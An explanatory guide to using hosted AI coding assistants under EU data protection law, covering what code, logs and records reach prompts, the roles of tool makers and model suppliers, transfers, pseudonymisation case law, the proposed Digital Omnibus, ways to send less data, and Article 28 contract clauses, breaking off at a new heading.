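# Using hosted AI coding assistants under EU data protection law, and the choice of providers

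## What a coding assistant sends out, and which rules then apply

A coding assistant is software that uses a language model to complete, explain, write or change program code. GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and most other well-known assistants use a hosted model, which runs on servers belonging to the tool's maker or another company. The developer's machine sends text to the model over the internet. This text is mostly source code, but it can contain personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name in a comment, an email address in a log or a customer record in a test file. When it does, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets out who may handle that data, under what contract and in which countries.

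AI coding tools are now widely used. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a 2026 report by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the Union's large border and security databases, cites two surveys in which more than 80% of developers used AI tools. The vendor Qodo surveyed 609 people, and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow surveyed nearly 50,000. Neither survey is specific to the EU, so the figure roughly indicates use across the profession, not the rate among European employers.

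### One request, from the editor to the model and back

Suppose a developer at an insurance company in Lyon is fixing the function that calculates a premium. As the developer types, the assistant collects the code around the cursor, adds snippets from other open tabs and sends it all to a language model. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions describes this sequence for Copilot. Everything sent to the model in one request, including what the software added, is called the prompt. If another tab holds a test file with real policyholders' names, the prompt can include those names without anyone having typed or pasted them into it.

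The prompt usually passes through an intermediate server before it reaches the model. For Copilot, Microsoft (2025) describes this server as a proxy that may check the request or limit the rate of requests before forwarding it. The model then generates an answer from the prompt, a step known as inference, and the answer streams back through the proxy to the editor.

Microsoft's training module *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* describes a filter on this route that removes names, addresses and identification numbers. GitHub's account of input processing mentions no such filter, so an organisation should not count on one without written confirmation. Inspecting the prompts directly is more reliable, where the tool allows it. JetBrains, a Czech maker of programming editors, explains in *Data handling* (2026) how a developer can open a log of the prompts that its AI Assistant sent during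 the current session.

Records remain in several places after the assistant answers. For Claude Code, a coding agent from the US company Anthropic, the company's *Data usage* page gives a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers. The program also keeps plain-text transcripts on the developer's own disk for 30 days by default. It sends telemetry (data such as timing, errors and usage patterns) separately. Anthropic's telemetry contains no code or file paths, and error reports go to another company, Sentry. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that the software removes known secrets, email addresses and file paths from those reports before sending them. If a developer uses the feedback command, Anthropic receives the full conversation, including code, and keeps it for five years.

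Some providers offer zero data retention, a contractual setting under which, with stated exceptions, they do not keep prompts and answers after responding. Whether an exception applies can depend on which model the user selects. In February 2025 Microsoft wrote that neither the proxy nor the model end stored Copilot requests. GitHub now warns that when a user selects Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retains prompts and outputs to run its misuse filters. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, this model and its successors up to Fable 5.2 require 30 days' retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise.

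### Completion, chat and agents

Line completion sends the least data. GitHub (2023) reported that the models behind Copilot could process about 6,000 characters at a time, perhaps 150 lines of code. Model capacity has grown a great deal since, but a completion request is still built around the cursor. The assistant sends these requests automatically, many times an hour, and nobody reviews the contents first.

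When a developer asks a question in chat, the software adds open files, details of the repository (the project's store of code and its history), the earlier conversation and, if an administrator allows it, web search results, according to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat. Developers also paste in material themselves, such as error logs when they are investigating a fault, and these logs often record which user encountered the error.

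An agent finds its own material by opening files and running commands, then reads the results and decides on the next step. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's agents covers a command-line version that works in the current directory and asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command. There is also a cloud version, which works on a temporary machine and can take in context from Jira, Slack, Microsoft Teams and Microsoft 365. With the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic copies the whole repository to a virtual machine that it manages. If the agent in Lyon queries a database to find out why a premium is wrong, the returned rows become part of the next prompt.

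In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each, and counted tokens, the short fragments in which a model reads and writes text. An agent's task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat of several rounds. Most were input, because the agent resends the entire history at every round. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) also found that most tokens were input, in a separate experiment that varied the code but kept the agent and task the same.

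The multiple overstates how much new material leaves the machine. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens. The first request then carries 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth carries 100,000, and the fifty requests total 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million. Only 100,000 of those tokens are new, and the other 96% are repeats. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measured a similar share in Claude Code, where the provider could read 96% of the input from a cache of earlier requests. For data protection, it is therefore more useful to know which files and outputs the agent has read than how many tokens it has sent. Once a customer record is in the history, it normally goes out again with each later request.

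Controls designed for the older modes do not always cover the newer ones. GitHub lets business customers exclude files from completion and chat, but in August 2026 its documentation still listed exclusion as unsupported in the Edit and Agent modes of Visual Studio Code and other editors. Exclusions have applied in the separate Copilot app and command-line tool only since September, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026).

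Some tools also send code that the developer has not asked about. The editor Cursor, now called Grok Build, builds a searchable index of any folder the developer opens, unless someone turns the feature off. Cursor's *安全性*, the Chinese version of its security page from before the renaming, describes how Cursor checks for changed files every ten minutes and uploads them. Cursor's servers convert the files into numerical representations for search and do not store the readable text for customers in privacy mode.

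### Who handles the request

The chain usually has five parties: the developer, the employer, the tool maker, the model supplier and the cloud host. Their roles under the GDPR depend on who decides why and how to process personal data.

The controller is the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Here the insurer is the controller because it chose the tool and set the work; the developer normally acts as part of the insurer. A processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. The tool maker is usually a processor under a business contract. A sub-processor is another company that the processor engages, such as the model supplier or the cloud host. Article 28 requires a contract between the controller and the processor, called the data processing agreement.

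These roles depend on what a company does with the data. If a tool maker acting as a processor trains its own models on customers' prompts, it is using them for its own purpose, so Article 28(10) treats it as a controller for that use. This is one reason employees' use of private accounts for work is a problem. Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' code unless they choose to provide it. On its consumer plans, it trains on users' code whenever their training setting is on, and then keeps the data for five years.

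One product can involve several companies. Claude models in GitHub Copilot run at Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Google Cloud. Including GitHub, four US companies are behind one entry in a French employer's model menu, so two countries are involved, France and the United States. Choosing a European tool maker does not necessarily reduce the number of companies. JetBrains runs some models on its own servers but also lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic as subcontractors. *JetBrains AI Assistant for IntelliJ IDEA*, guidance from the British environment ministry, Defra, for its own developers, describes data passing from JetBrains in Prague through EU servers to OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States.

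The *Subprocessor List* from the editor maker Zed Industries, dated 16 November 2026, names 25 companies for the company's two products and gives the purpose and data location of each. Four supply hosted models, and 23 of the 25 keep data only in the United States. If a customer connects its own account with a model supplier, that supplier works under its agreement with the customer and is no longer Zed's sub-processor.

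The tool maker may still receive requests when a customer uses its own account with a model supplier. Cursor routed requests through its servers at Amazon first, even when the customer supplied an OpenAI key. It could also send background tasks to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, regardless of which supplier the developer had selected, but it did not use models the customer had blocked.

The companies behind a coding assistant can change after an organisation approves it. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it on 30 November. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) adds that access to OpenAI's models continues only temporarily, with no end date announced. An organisation that approved Cursor in the spring now has a different owner to assess, and may soon have different suppliers.

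### Storage, inference and legal reach

Chapter V of the GDPR regulates transfers, which occur when personal data is made available to a recipient outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, a European Commission finding that a country, or certified companies in it, protect personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. The 2023 decision on the Data Privacy Framework covers US companies that certify to the framework's rules. Where no adequacy decision applies, exporters commonly use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved contract terms. They must also check whether the destination's law and practice undermine those terms, which is called a transfer impact assessment.

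Vendors' statements about location tend to run three questions together.

**Where does the provider store the data?** Under a data residency commitment, the provider stores data, and sometimes also processes it, in a named region. Zero data retention limits what the provider keeps. Neither commitment determines where the model runs unless its wording covers processing.

A provider can keep its logs in Frankfurt but send each prompt to a model in Virginia for inference. If the recipient there is a separate company, sending the prompt is a transfer, even if that company deletes it a second later. Using EU servers doesn't necessarily keep data in the EU. JetBrains, for example, sends data through EU servers on the way to OpenAI in the United States.

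Which states can compel access to the data depends on which companies hold or control it and which governments have power over those companies. US law can in some circumstances oblige a US company to produce data it holds in a data centre in Ireland. The nationality of the model is a poor guide. For example, Copilot offers Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on hardware they choose. GitHub and Microsoft run Kimi on servers in the United States and do not send prompts to Moonshot, so the companies with access to the prompts are American.

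Under Article 3 of the GDPR, an organisation established in the EU is bound by the regulation wherever the processing takes place, so the GDPR still applies to the insurer if it chooses a provider abroad.

### What the GDPR leaves out

The GDPR does not cover a pricing algorithm that contains no personal data, but other rules may still apply, so a tool that passes every data protection check may still be unsuitable for it. EU trade secret law protects confidential business information only if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and careless use of an outside service could weaken the insurer's claim to protection. The insurer's contracts with clients or software suppliers may also forbid disclosure, and financial firms have sector rules on outsourced computing services.

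The exclusion also does not cover records about the developer. Even when the code contains no personal data, the developer has an account, and a record of when a named employee worked and which suggestions they accepted relates to an identifiable person.

The regulation largely does not apply to private individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes. For example, someone writing a program to sort family photographs needs no data processing agreement. The exemption does not cover freelance work, which has a professional purpose, or the company that supplies the tool. EU institutions and agencies, including eu-LISA, follow a separate regulation.

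### The decisions, in order

An organisation in the insurer's position has six decisions to take. The order matters, because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

1. Which personal data could reach the prompts, indexes and logs, and can the organisation keep them out?
2. Which kind of assistant does the work require? An agent with access to a live database needs a different answer from line completion.
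3. Which companies will receive the data, in what role, and does the data processing agreement cover the features and models that developers will actually use?
4. For each recipient outside the European Economic Area, what is the legal basis for the transfer, and does it hold up against the destination's law?
5. If a risk remains, would an EU region, a European provider or an open-weight model on the organisation's own hardware reduce it enough to justify the cost?
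6. Does the use call for a data protection impact assessment, the written risk assessment that Article 35 requires where processing is likely to put people at high risk? Who approves the tool, with which settings, and what change of model, supplier or owner reopens the approval?

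## Finding personal data in code, prompts and logs

To judge an assistant, an organisation first needs to know which personal data the assistant could read. The register of processing activities required by Article 30 of the GDPR is a starting point, but it usually lists activities such as payroll and claims handling, not the folders of a code repository. The insurer in Lyon therefore needs a second, more detailed list. This is easiest to draw up one repository at a time, with a developer who knows the code and a colleague who knows the data protection rules.

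### An inventory by source

| Source | Whose data | How they enter a prompt | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit authors and comments | Current and former developers, outside contributors, anyone a comment names | The assistant reads an open file, or an agent runs a command that shows who changed each line | The command `git shortlog -sne --all` lists every author's name and email address |
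| Test fixtures (sample data for automated tests) | Customers, if someone copied real records | The file is open in another tab, or an agent reads it after a test fails | Test folders; ask where each file came from |
| Database dumps | Customers, claimants, employees | An agent opens the file to learn how the tables fit together | Files ending in .sql, .csv or .bak |
| Error logs | Customers and staff who met the error | A developer pastes an extract, or an agent opens the log | One day's log from each service |
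| Configuration files | Administrators, on-call staff, owners of test accounts | An agent reads the settings to start the program | .env files, lists of alert recipients |
| Tickets | Customers who reported a fault, colleagues who replied | A developer pastes the ticket, or a connected agent fetches it | Recent bug reports and their attachments |
| Tool output | Anyone in a system that the agent can query | The result of each command joins the next prompt | The databases and services that the developer's login opens |
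| Account and telemetry data | The developer | They mostly travel outside the prompt, as login and usage records | The vendor's administration console and telemetry settings |

Work details count as personal data. An email address containing an employee's first name, surname and company identifies that employee, while a shared address such as info@ normally doesn't identify anyone. The GDPR does not cover data about dead people, but a dead policyholder's file usually names living relatives.

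Deleting a file does not clear it from the repository. Git, which most teams use to manage versions of their code, keeps earlier versions, so an agent may still find a customer export that someone removed years ago. A search for personal data should cover the full history, as well as files on the developer's disk that Git ignores.

There may be no tool output to inspect until the agent runs a command, so the insurer should instead list what the agent can query. An agent often runs with the developer's permissions. If those permissions include reading the live customer database, the inventory should include every policyholder.

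For each source, the insurer should record whose data appears and in which fields, whether developers need it, and how to keep out any data they don't need. It can then test this inventory by asking a developer to do an ordinary task and checking the prompt log in JetBrains AI Assistant, or the transcript that Claude Code saves, for personal data missing from the inventory.

Figures on how often personal data reach a prompt come mostly from companies that sell protection against such leaks. Harmonic Security's *From Payrolls to Patents* (2025) found sensitive data in 8.5% of the workplace prompts it examined, and almost half of that was customer data. The prompts went to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, where people mostly choose what to type or paste. The rate could be quite different for an agent that gathers its own material.

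### When a coded record is still personal data

Many logs contain a code in place of a name. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation when nobody can attribute the data to a person without additional information, such as a lookup table, that the organisation keeps separately. Data are anonymous, and outside the regulation, only if the person is not identifiable. Under Recital 26, this depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, time and available technology.

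The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this test in *Breyer* (C-582/14) in 2016. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected that federal government websites stored visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. The government could not identify a visitor from the address alone, but the visitor's internet provider could. The Court held that the address was personal data for the website operator if the operator had legal means of obtaining the missing information. It would not be personal data if the law prohibited identification or if identification took disproportionate effort. A commentary on Mondaq describes the test as relative and dependent on context, so the same address can be personal data for one holder and not for another.

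In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), the Court of Justice applied this reasoning to a company that receives coded data. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks in the EU, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of the comments to the auditor Deloitte. The Board had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions, found that the Board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

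In September 2025, the CJEU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the coding really prevents the recipient from identifying anyone, the data can be personal for the sender but not for the recipient. The Board still had to inform people, whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because that duty depended on the Board's own position when it collected the comments.

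The Court also held that a personal opinion relates to its author, regardless of the opinion's content, purpose or effects. If a reviewer writes in a ticket or code review that a colleague's function is careless, the remark is data about both the reviewer and the colleague.

The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's definitions match the GDPR's, so Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* treats the ruling as directly relevant to private companies. A case note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, also reads it as explicit confirmation of the relative approach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter view in the pseudonymisation guidelines it adopted in January 2025. Under them, data remain personal if the controller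 "or someone else" can link them to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). That test is too broad to apply to recipients after the September judgment.

The Court sent the case back to the General Court (CJEU, official notice in *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025) and did not itself decide whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

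### Hashed IDs in a log

Suppose the insurer's log replaces each customer's phone number with a hash, a string that a formula calculates from the number. The log is still personal data for the insurer, because the same number always gives the same string, so the insurer can hash its own customer list and match the results. Whether the log is also personal data for the company that hosts the model depends on how the insurer made the hash and what else the insurer sends.

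A plain hash of a phone number gives little protection. French mobile numbers start with 06 or 07 and have eight more digits, which makes 200 million combinations. One modern graphics card can calculate billions of hashes a second with the common SHA-256 function, so the host could try every number in under a second. It could also check hashed email addresses against a list from an old data leak. A court might still find that the host was not reasonably likely to do this, but the insurer could hardly argue that the effort was disproportionate. A random code or a hash made with a secret key is much safer, provided the insurer keeps the lookup table or key to itself.

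Agents make that condition hard to meet. If an agent reads the coded log and later opens the lookup table, or a configuration file containing the key, the host receives both in one conversation. Other fields in the log may also identify someone. A postcode and the date of a house fire could identify one family without anyone reversing the hash.

The GDPR still applies to the insurer even if it pseudonymises the data well. It must have a legal basis for using the data, keep it secure and tell customers who receives it. *EDPS v SRB* did not settle whether a sender also needs a data processing agreement and a transfer mechanism when the recipient cannot identify anyone. The insurer should have both in place because it cannot guarantee that no name will reach a prompt.

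### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws that would add a relative test to the definition of personal data. Under the proposed addition to Article 4(1), which National Law Review prints in full, information would not be personal for an entity that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that entity merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

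*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the change as codifying *EDPS v SRB*. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) disagreed in their joint response and urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying it was inconsistent with the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The sentence about later recipients is the hardest to reconcile with earlier judgments. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers (C-319/22), the Court held that the numbers could indirectly be personal data for the manufacturers supplying them if the businesses receiving them could reasonably identify the owners.

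The new definition could greatly affect the use of coding assistants. Millendorf, a lawyer at the US firm Foley & Lardner, counts it among the most significant changes in the proposal. Under the Commission's wording, a log with well-made codes might not be personal data for the model host. The insurer could then argue that it needs no transfer mechanism to send the log abroad.

The member states did not accept the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the position keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. However, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the same 179-page text as containing a relative definition.

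The drafting history probably explains the difference. An earlier draft from the Council of the EU placed the pseudonymisation rules in a new Article 29a, moved parts of the recitals on identifiability into the binding text, and included a request for an opinion from the EDPB. Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that a later draft, of 3 September, left the general definition alone but treated pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual. So the Council can leave Article 4(1) unchanged and still introduce a relative test elsewhere.

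The package would also affect AI training. The Commission's Article 88c would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, which does not require consent. Another provision would allow some residual sensitive data, such as health information, to remain in training sets. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the Council also supports legitimate interest as a basis for training and keeps people's right to object. The Council added safeguards to the exception for sensitive data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). These changes would not release a provider from a contract that forbids training on customers' prompts.

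The Commission would also relax the rules on reporting data breaches, which matter if someone discloses customer records in a prompt without authority. A controller would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator, and would need to do so only if the breach was likely to pose a high risk.

Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own, and negotiations cannot begin until Parliament does. Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading the work, said in July that the reform should not change the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). A separate omnibus on the AI Act became law in July 2026, but it mainly delays duties under that act and does not change what counts as personal data. In December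 2026 the insurer must therefore work with the existing definition as the Court interprets it.

### Ways to send less

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose (data minimisation). The most reliable way to apply this to coding assistants is to keep real records off the developer's machine. The next best is to restrict what the assistant can read, and the last resort is to filter the prompt.

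**Synthetic fixtures** are test data that a program generates. Libraries such as Faker produce plausible names, addresses and account numbers that describe no real customer, so it does not matter where the assistant sends them. But generated data can be too regular to reproduce a fault. A bug may appear only with an apostrophe in a surname or a policy from before a system change, and the quickest way to reproduce it is to copy in the customer's real record. The developer should instead copy only the unusual feature and invent everything else. Masking real records is less safe, because a birth date, a postcode and a claims history can identify someone without a name.

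**Limits on agent access** work best when the operating system enforces them. The insurer can run the agent in a container, an isolated environment with only the project folder, and give it a login to a test database instead of the live one. Restrictions inside the assistant are weaker, because a rule may stop the agent's file-reading tool from opening a log but still let a script that the agent writes and runs open it. Asking the developer to approve each command helps less over time, as people who see dozens of requests an hour tend to stop reading them. Connections to ticket systems and chat services need their own limits, because the container does not restrict what those services return.

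**Ignore files** list the files and folders that the assistant should skip, such as `logs/` or `*.sql`. They take minutes to set up and suit data that stay in a known place. They don't cover a customer record pasted into a source file or rows returned by a database query. Coverage can also vary between modes of the same product. GitHub's content exclusion, for example, has gaps in agent modes. The insurer should test the rule in every mode its developers use by placing a file containing an invented name in an excluded folder and asking the assistant about it.

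**Secret scanning** looks for passwords, access keys and similar credentials by matching known formats and flagging strings that seem too random to be ordinary text. A key may not be personal data itself, but it can give access to a database that contains personal data. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025*, GitGuardian, a French company that sells such a scanner, reported finding at least one secret in 6.4% of about 20,000 public repositories where Copilot was active, compared with 4.6% of all public repositories. The difference does not establish that Copilot caused the leaks, because its users may work on different kinds of project. Still, an assistant working in an ordinary repository has a fair chance of coming across a live credential.

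Secret scanners, which look for credentials in code, have to compromise between missing secrets and raising false alarms. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak et al., 2023) tested nine scanners on repositories with known secrets. Gitleaks, a free tool, found 88% of the secrets, but only 46% of its reports were correct. GitHub's scanner had the highest share of correct reports, at 75%, but missed more secrets. The tools have changed since then, so it makes sense to test a scanner on the insurer's own code before relying on it. Secret scanners also miss customers' names and addresses, because these are not credentials.

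**Redaction before sending** puts a filter between the editor and the model. Fixed patterns work well for email addresses and for bank account numbers, which contain check digits. Names need a language model or a trained classifier, and their results vary. *Can Zero-Shot Commercial APIs Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text DeIdentification?* (Kocaman et al., 2025) compared four systems on 48 medical documents using the F1 score, which combines the share of real identifiers found with the share of flagged items that were correct. A product from John Snow Labs scored 96%, Microsoft's service 91%, Amazon's 83% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 79%.

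The researchers work for John Snow Labs, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Medical notes are also written in sentences, which give a classifier more context than a log line does. A surname inside a variable name, such as `dupont_override`, is harder to spot. Redaction can also break the task. If the filter replaces every customer number with the same placeholder, the assistant can no longer match lines that concern the same customer. Giving each customer a distinct, consistent placeholder solves this, but the result is pseudonymised data, and the insurer must keep the lookup table away from the agent.

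### A billing bug and 200 customer records

Suppose the insurer has charged some customers twice, and a developer asks an agent to find out why. The agent reads the billing code, runs a command that shows who last changed it, and prints the whole billing log. The log holds one record for each of 200 customers, with a name, an email address, a bank account number, a policy number, a renewal date and an amount. Fifteen records also have a note from the call centre, such as "husband died in March, please stop the direct debit".

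The fault occurs when a policy renews on the 31st. In a shorter month, the program charges the customer on the last day and again on the first of the next month. Three records with the fault and three without would have been enough to see this.

The table below compares what the agent sent with what it needed. The comparison uses a hypothetical filter that recognises every email address and bank account number and 90% of names, but has no rule for the insurer's own policy numbers.

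| Field | Values sent | Values needed | Values the filter would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 200 | 0 | 180 |
| Email address | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Bank account number | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Policy number | 200 | 6, as invented labels | 0 |
| Renewal date | 200 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount | 200 | 6 | 0 |
| Call-centre note | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,215** | **18** | **580** |

The filter would have removed just under half of the values, including the bank details, which could cause the most direct financial harm. The other 635 would still have gone to the model host. These included twenty customers' names and the notes, which may describe illness or bereavement without containing a name or number. The policy numbers would still identify all 200 people to the insurer.

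The command that showed who had changed the code also returned the names and email addresses of three colleagues, and the developer's account details went to the tool maker separately. Including the customers, the task sent out data about 204 people. Resending the log with later requests would not increase that number.

The developer can reconstruct most of this from the session transcript by finding the command that printed the log and checking what it returned. Ending the session stops the agent from sending the log again but does not delete the provider's copies, so the insurer also needs to know how long the provider keeps them and how to request deletion. If the contract did not allow the provider to receive these data, the insurer must assess whether the disclosure was a breach it has to report.

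A different instruction would have avoided nearly all of it. The developer could have told the agent not to open the log, and to write a script that counted double charges by day of the month. The script would run on the insurer's own machine and print at most 31 totals, with almost all the double charges on the 31st. The agent could then confirm the fault with an invented customer whose policy renews on that date. The developer should run the script outside the agent's session and copy back only the totals, because a crashing script often prints the record it was processing.

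## Reading the data processing agreement

The contract with the provider largely determines how the provider may use the 200 customer records from the billing log, who may read them and when the provider must delete them. Providers usually write this contract and offer the same text to every customer. The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors allow this, but make customers responsible for the terms they agree to, even if they had no power to change them. If a standard agreement lacks something that Article 28 requires, the insurer must get it added or choose another tool.

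### Who is the controller, and for which use

The insurer is normally the controller for the prompts its developers send, and the provider is its processor when it answers them. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company that provides general IT support and regularly has access to a lot of personal data is a processor, even though handling that data is not the point of the contract. An outside specialist who fixes a single software bug, with incidental and very limited access to personal data, is not a processor. A provider whose agent reads repositories and logs every day is much closer to the support company, which weakens any objection that it sells code generation and sees personal data only by accident.

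Like training on prompts, using customer data for product development or analytics makes a provider a controller, because customers do not normally instruct a processor to do this, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's note *CNIL restricts the use of data by processors*. Since 2022 the CNIL, the French regulator, has allowed this kind of reuse only if the customer authorises it in writing, after checking that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. If the insurer in Lyon switches on a setting that permits training, it is making its own decision about its customers' data and must be able to justify it.

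The insurer cannot tell who its processor is from the name of the model. Anthropic is the processor when a customer uses Claude through Anthropic's own API (the connection through which software sends requests to a model), Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company is the processor and its retention terms apply. Two teams at the insurer could therefore be using the same model under different agreements.

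### The lawful basis for prompts and for training

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a controller needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data. A processor relies on the controller's basis and does not need its own to answer prompts. For software maintenance, the insurer would usually rely on its legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out the three parts of this test:

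1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, which means that no less intrusive method would achieve it.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

Sending the records to fix the billing bug would fail the second part of the test. Correct billing is a legitimate interest, but fixing the bug did not require 200 real records, so the insurer would lack a lawful basis for most of the data it sent, even under a flawless contract. Any health data in the call-centre notes would also need an exception under Article 9, which has none for legitimate interest.

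A provider that trains on prompts for its own purposes needs its own legal basis. GitHub named AI development as a legitimate interest for users in the European Economic Area and the UK in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (25 March 2026). The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, but the provider must also meet the other two parts of the test.

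GitHub reports that after it trained on Microsoft employees' interactions with Copilot, users accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. It expects data from a wider group of users to help with a wider range of work. The increase is evidence that the data are useful, but GitHub would also have to show that it could not achieve the same result with less personal data. It says it filters out sensitive data and removes identifying details where possible, which should count in its favour if the filters work well.

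GitHub has a stronger case for using developers' data than for using data about the people in their files. The EDPB gives weight to what people can reasonably expect, which depends partly on their relationship with the company and whether they know about the processing. Developers received a notice and can turn training off. A policyholder whose name is in an open test file has no relationship with GitHub and has probably never heard of the setting. People also have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interest, but policyholders can hardly use it if they don't know that GitHub has their data.

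The opinion leaves regulators a lot of room to disagree on such questions. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion. Lölfing expects national authorities to take different approaches as a result.

The opinion also affects the choice of model. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, authorities should consider whether an organisation deploying it made an appropriate check first. The EDPB mentions checking where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check can be lighter where the risk is lower, so for line completion, a dated note of what the provider publishes about its training data, and of any decisions against it, would probably be enough. If the model is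 demonstrably anonymous, the unlawful training should not make its later use unlawful.

### Article 28(3), clause by clause

Article 28(3) first requires the contract to describe the processing, including its purpose and duration, the types of data and the groups of people concerned. A standard agreement may describe the data only as "any data the customer submits". The EDPB's guidelines call for more detail, which the insurer can take from the inventory it drew up from its repositories. For example, it can list developers' names and email addresses in commit records and policyholders' contact details in logs.

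The article then sets out eight duties, (a) to (h). The table gives invented examples of how an agreement for a coding assistant might cover each one.

| Duty | Good clause | Bad clause |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Follow instructions | The provider uses prompts, files and tool output only to answer requests and keep the service secure | The provider uses content "to provide and improve our services" |
| (b) Confidentiality | Only named support and security roles may open prompts; all have signed confidentiality terms, and the provider logs each access | Staff and partners may read content "for quality purposes" |
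| (c) Security | An annex lists encryption, access controls and separation between customers; changes need the customer's approval | "Commercially reasonable" measures, with no annex |
| (d) Sub-processors | A complete list, 30 days' notice by email and a right to object | A web page that the provider may change at any time |
| (e) Individuals' rights | The provider finds and deletes stored prompts by account and date within ten days | Users may delete their chat history; the provider gives no help with logs or indexes |
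| (f) Breaches and impact assessments | Notice within 24 hours of discovery, and the facts needed for an assessment | Notice once the provider has finished its investigation |
| (g) Deletion or return | The customer chooses; the provider clears prompts, indexes and backups within 30 days and confirms this in writing | The provider keeps data "as long as necessary" for its business |
| (h) Audit | A yearly independent report, answers to questions and an inspection where there is good reason | A certificate logo on the provider's website |

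The most important word to look for in the instructions clause is "improve", which could cover fixing a crash or training the next model. The insurer should ask for an express ban on training that also binds the provider's affiliates, and should check whether the ban covers feedback. In Claude Code, a developer who agrees to share a session after a satisfaction survey uploads the full transcript and the raw log file. Anthropic first removes keys it recognises, but not source code or file contents. It keeps the upload for up to six months and does not train on it. Employers can disable the sharing request by policy.

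Clause (a) allows a processor to depart from its instructions only when EU or member state law requires it to. Some agreements widen this to any "law or binding order of a governmental body", which would include an order from a US court. The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) concludes that the wider wording does not in itself infringe Article 28(3)(a). However, the wording does not release the provider from the GDPR or turn a foreign order into an instruction from the customer. For data sent outside the European Economic Area, the EDPB considers the wording unlikely to be enough on its own. The agreement should also specify which transfers the insurer permits and on what basis.

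Clause (e) is harder to apply to prompts than to an ordinary customer database. If a policyholder asks the insurer to erase their data, the provider may have no way to search its stored prompts by name. The insurer can usually work out which developer's session contained the record, and when, so searching by account and date is more practical. The insurer normally has one month to reply, including any time spent waiting for the provider.

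The insurer should also check how the provider can change the agreement. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the provider must notify the customer directly of a proposed change and get the customer's approval. Posting a new version on a website does not satisfy Article 28.

### How far down the chain to check

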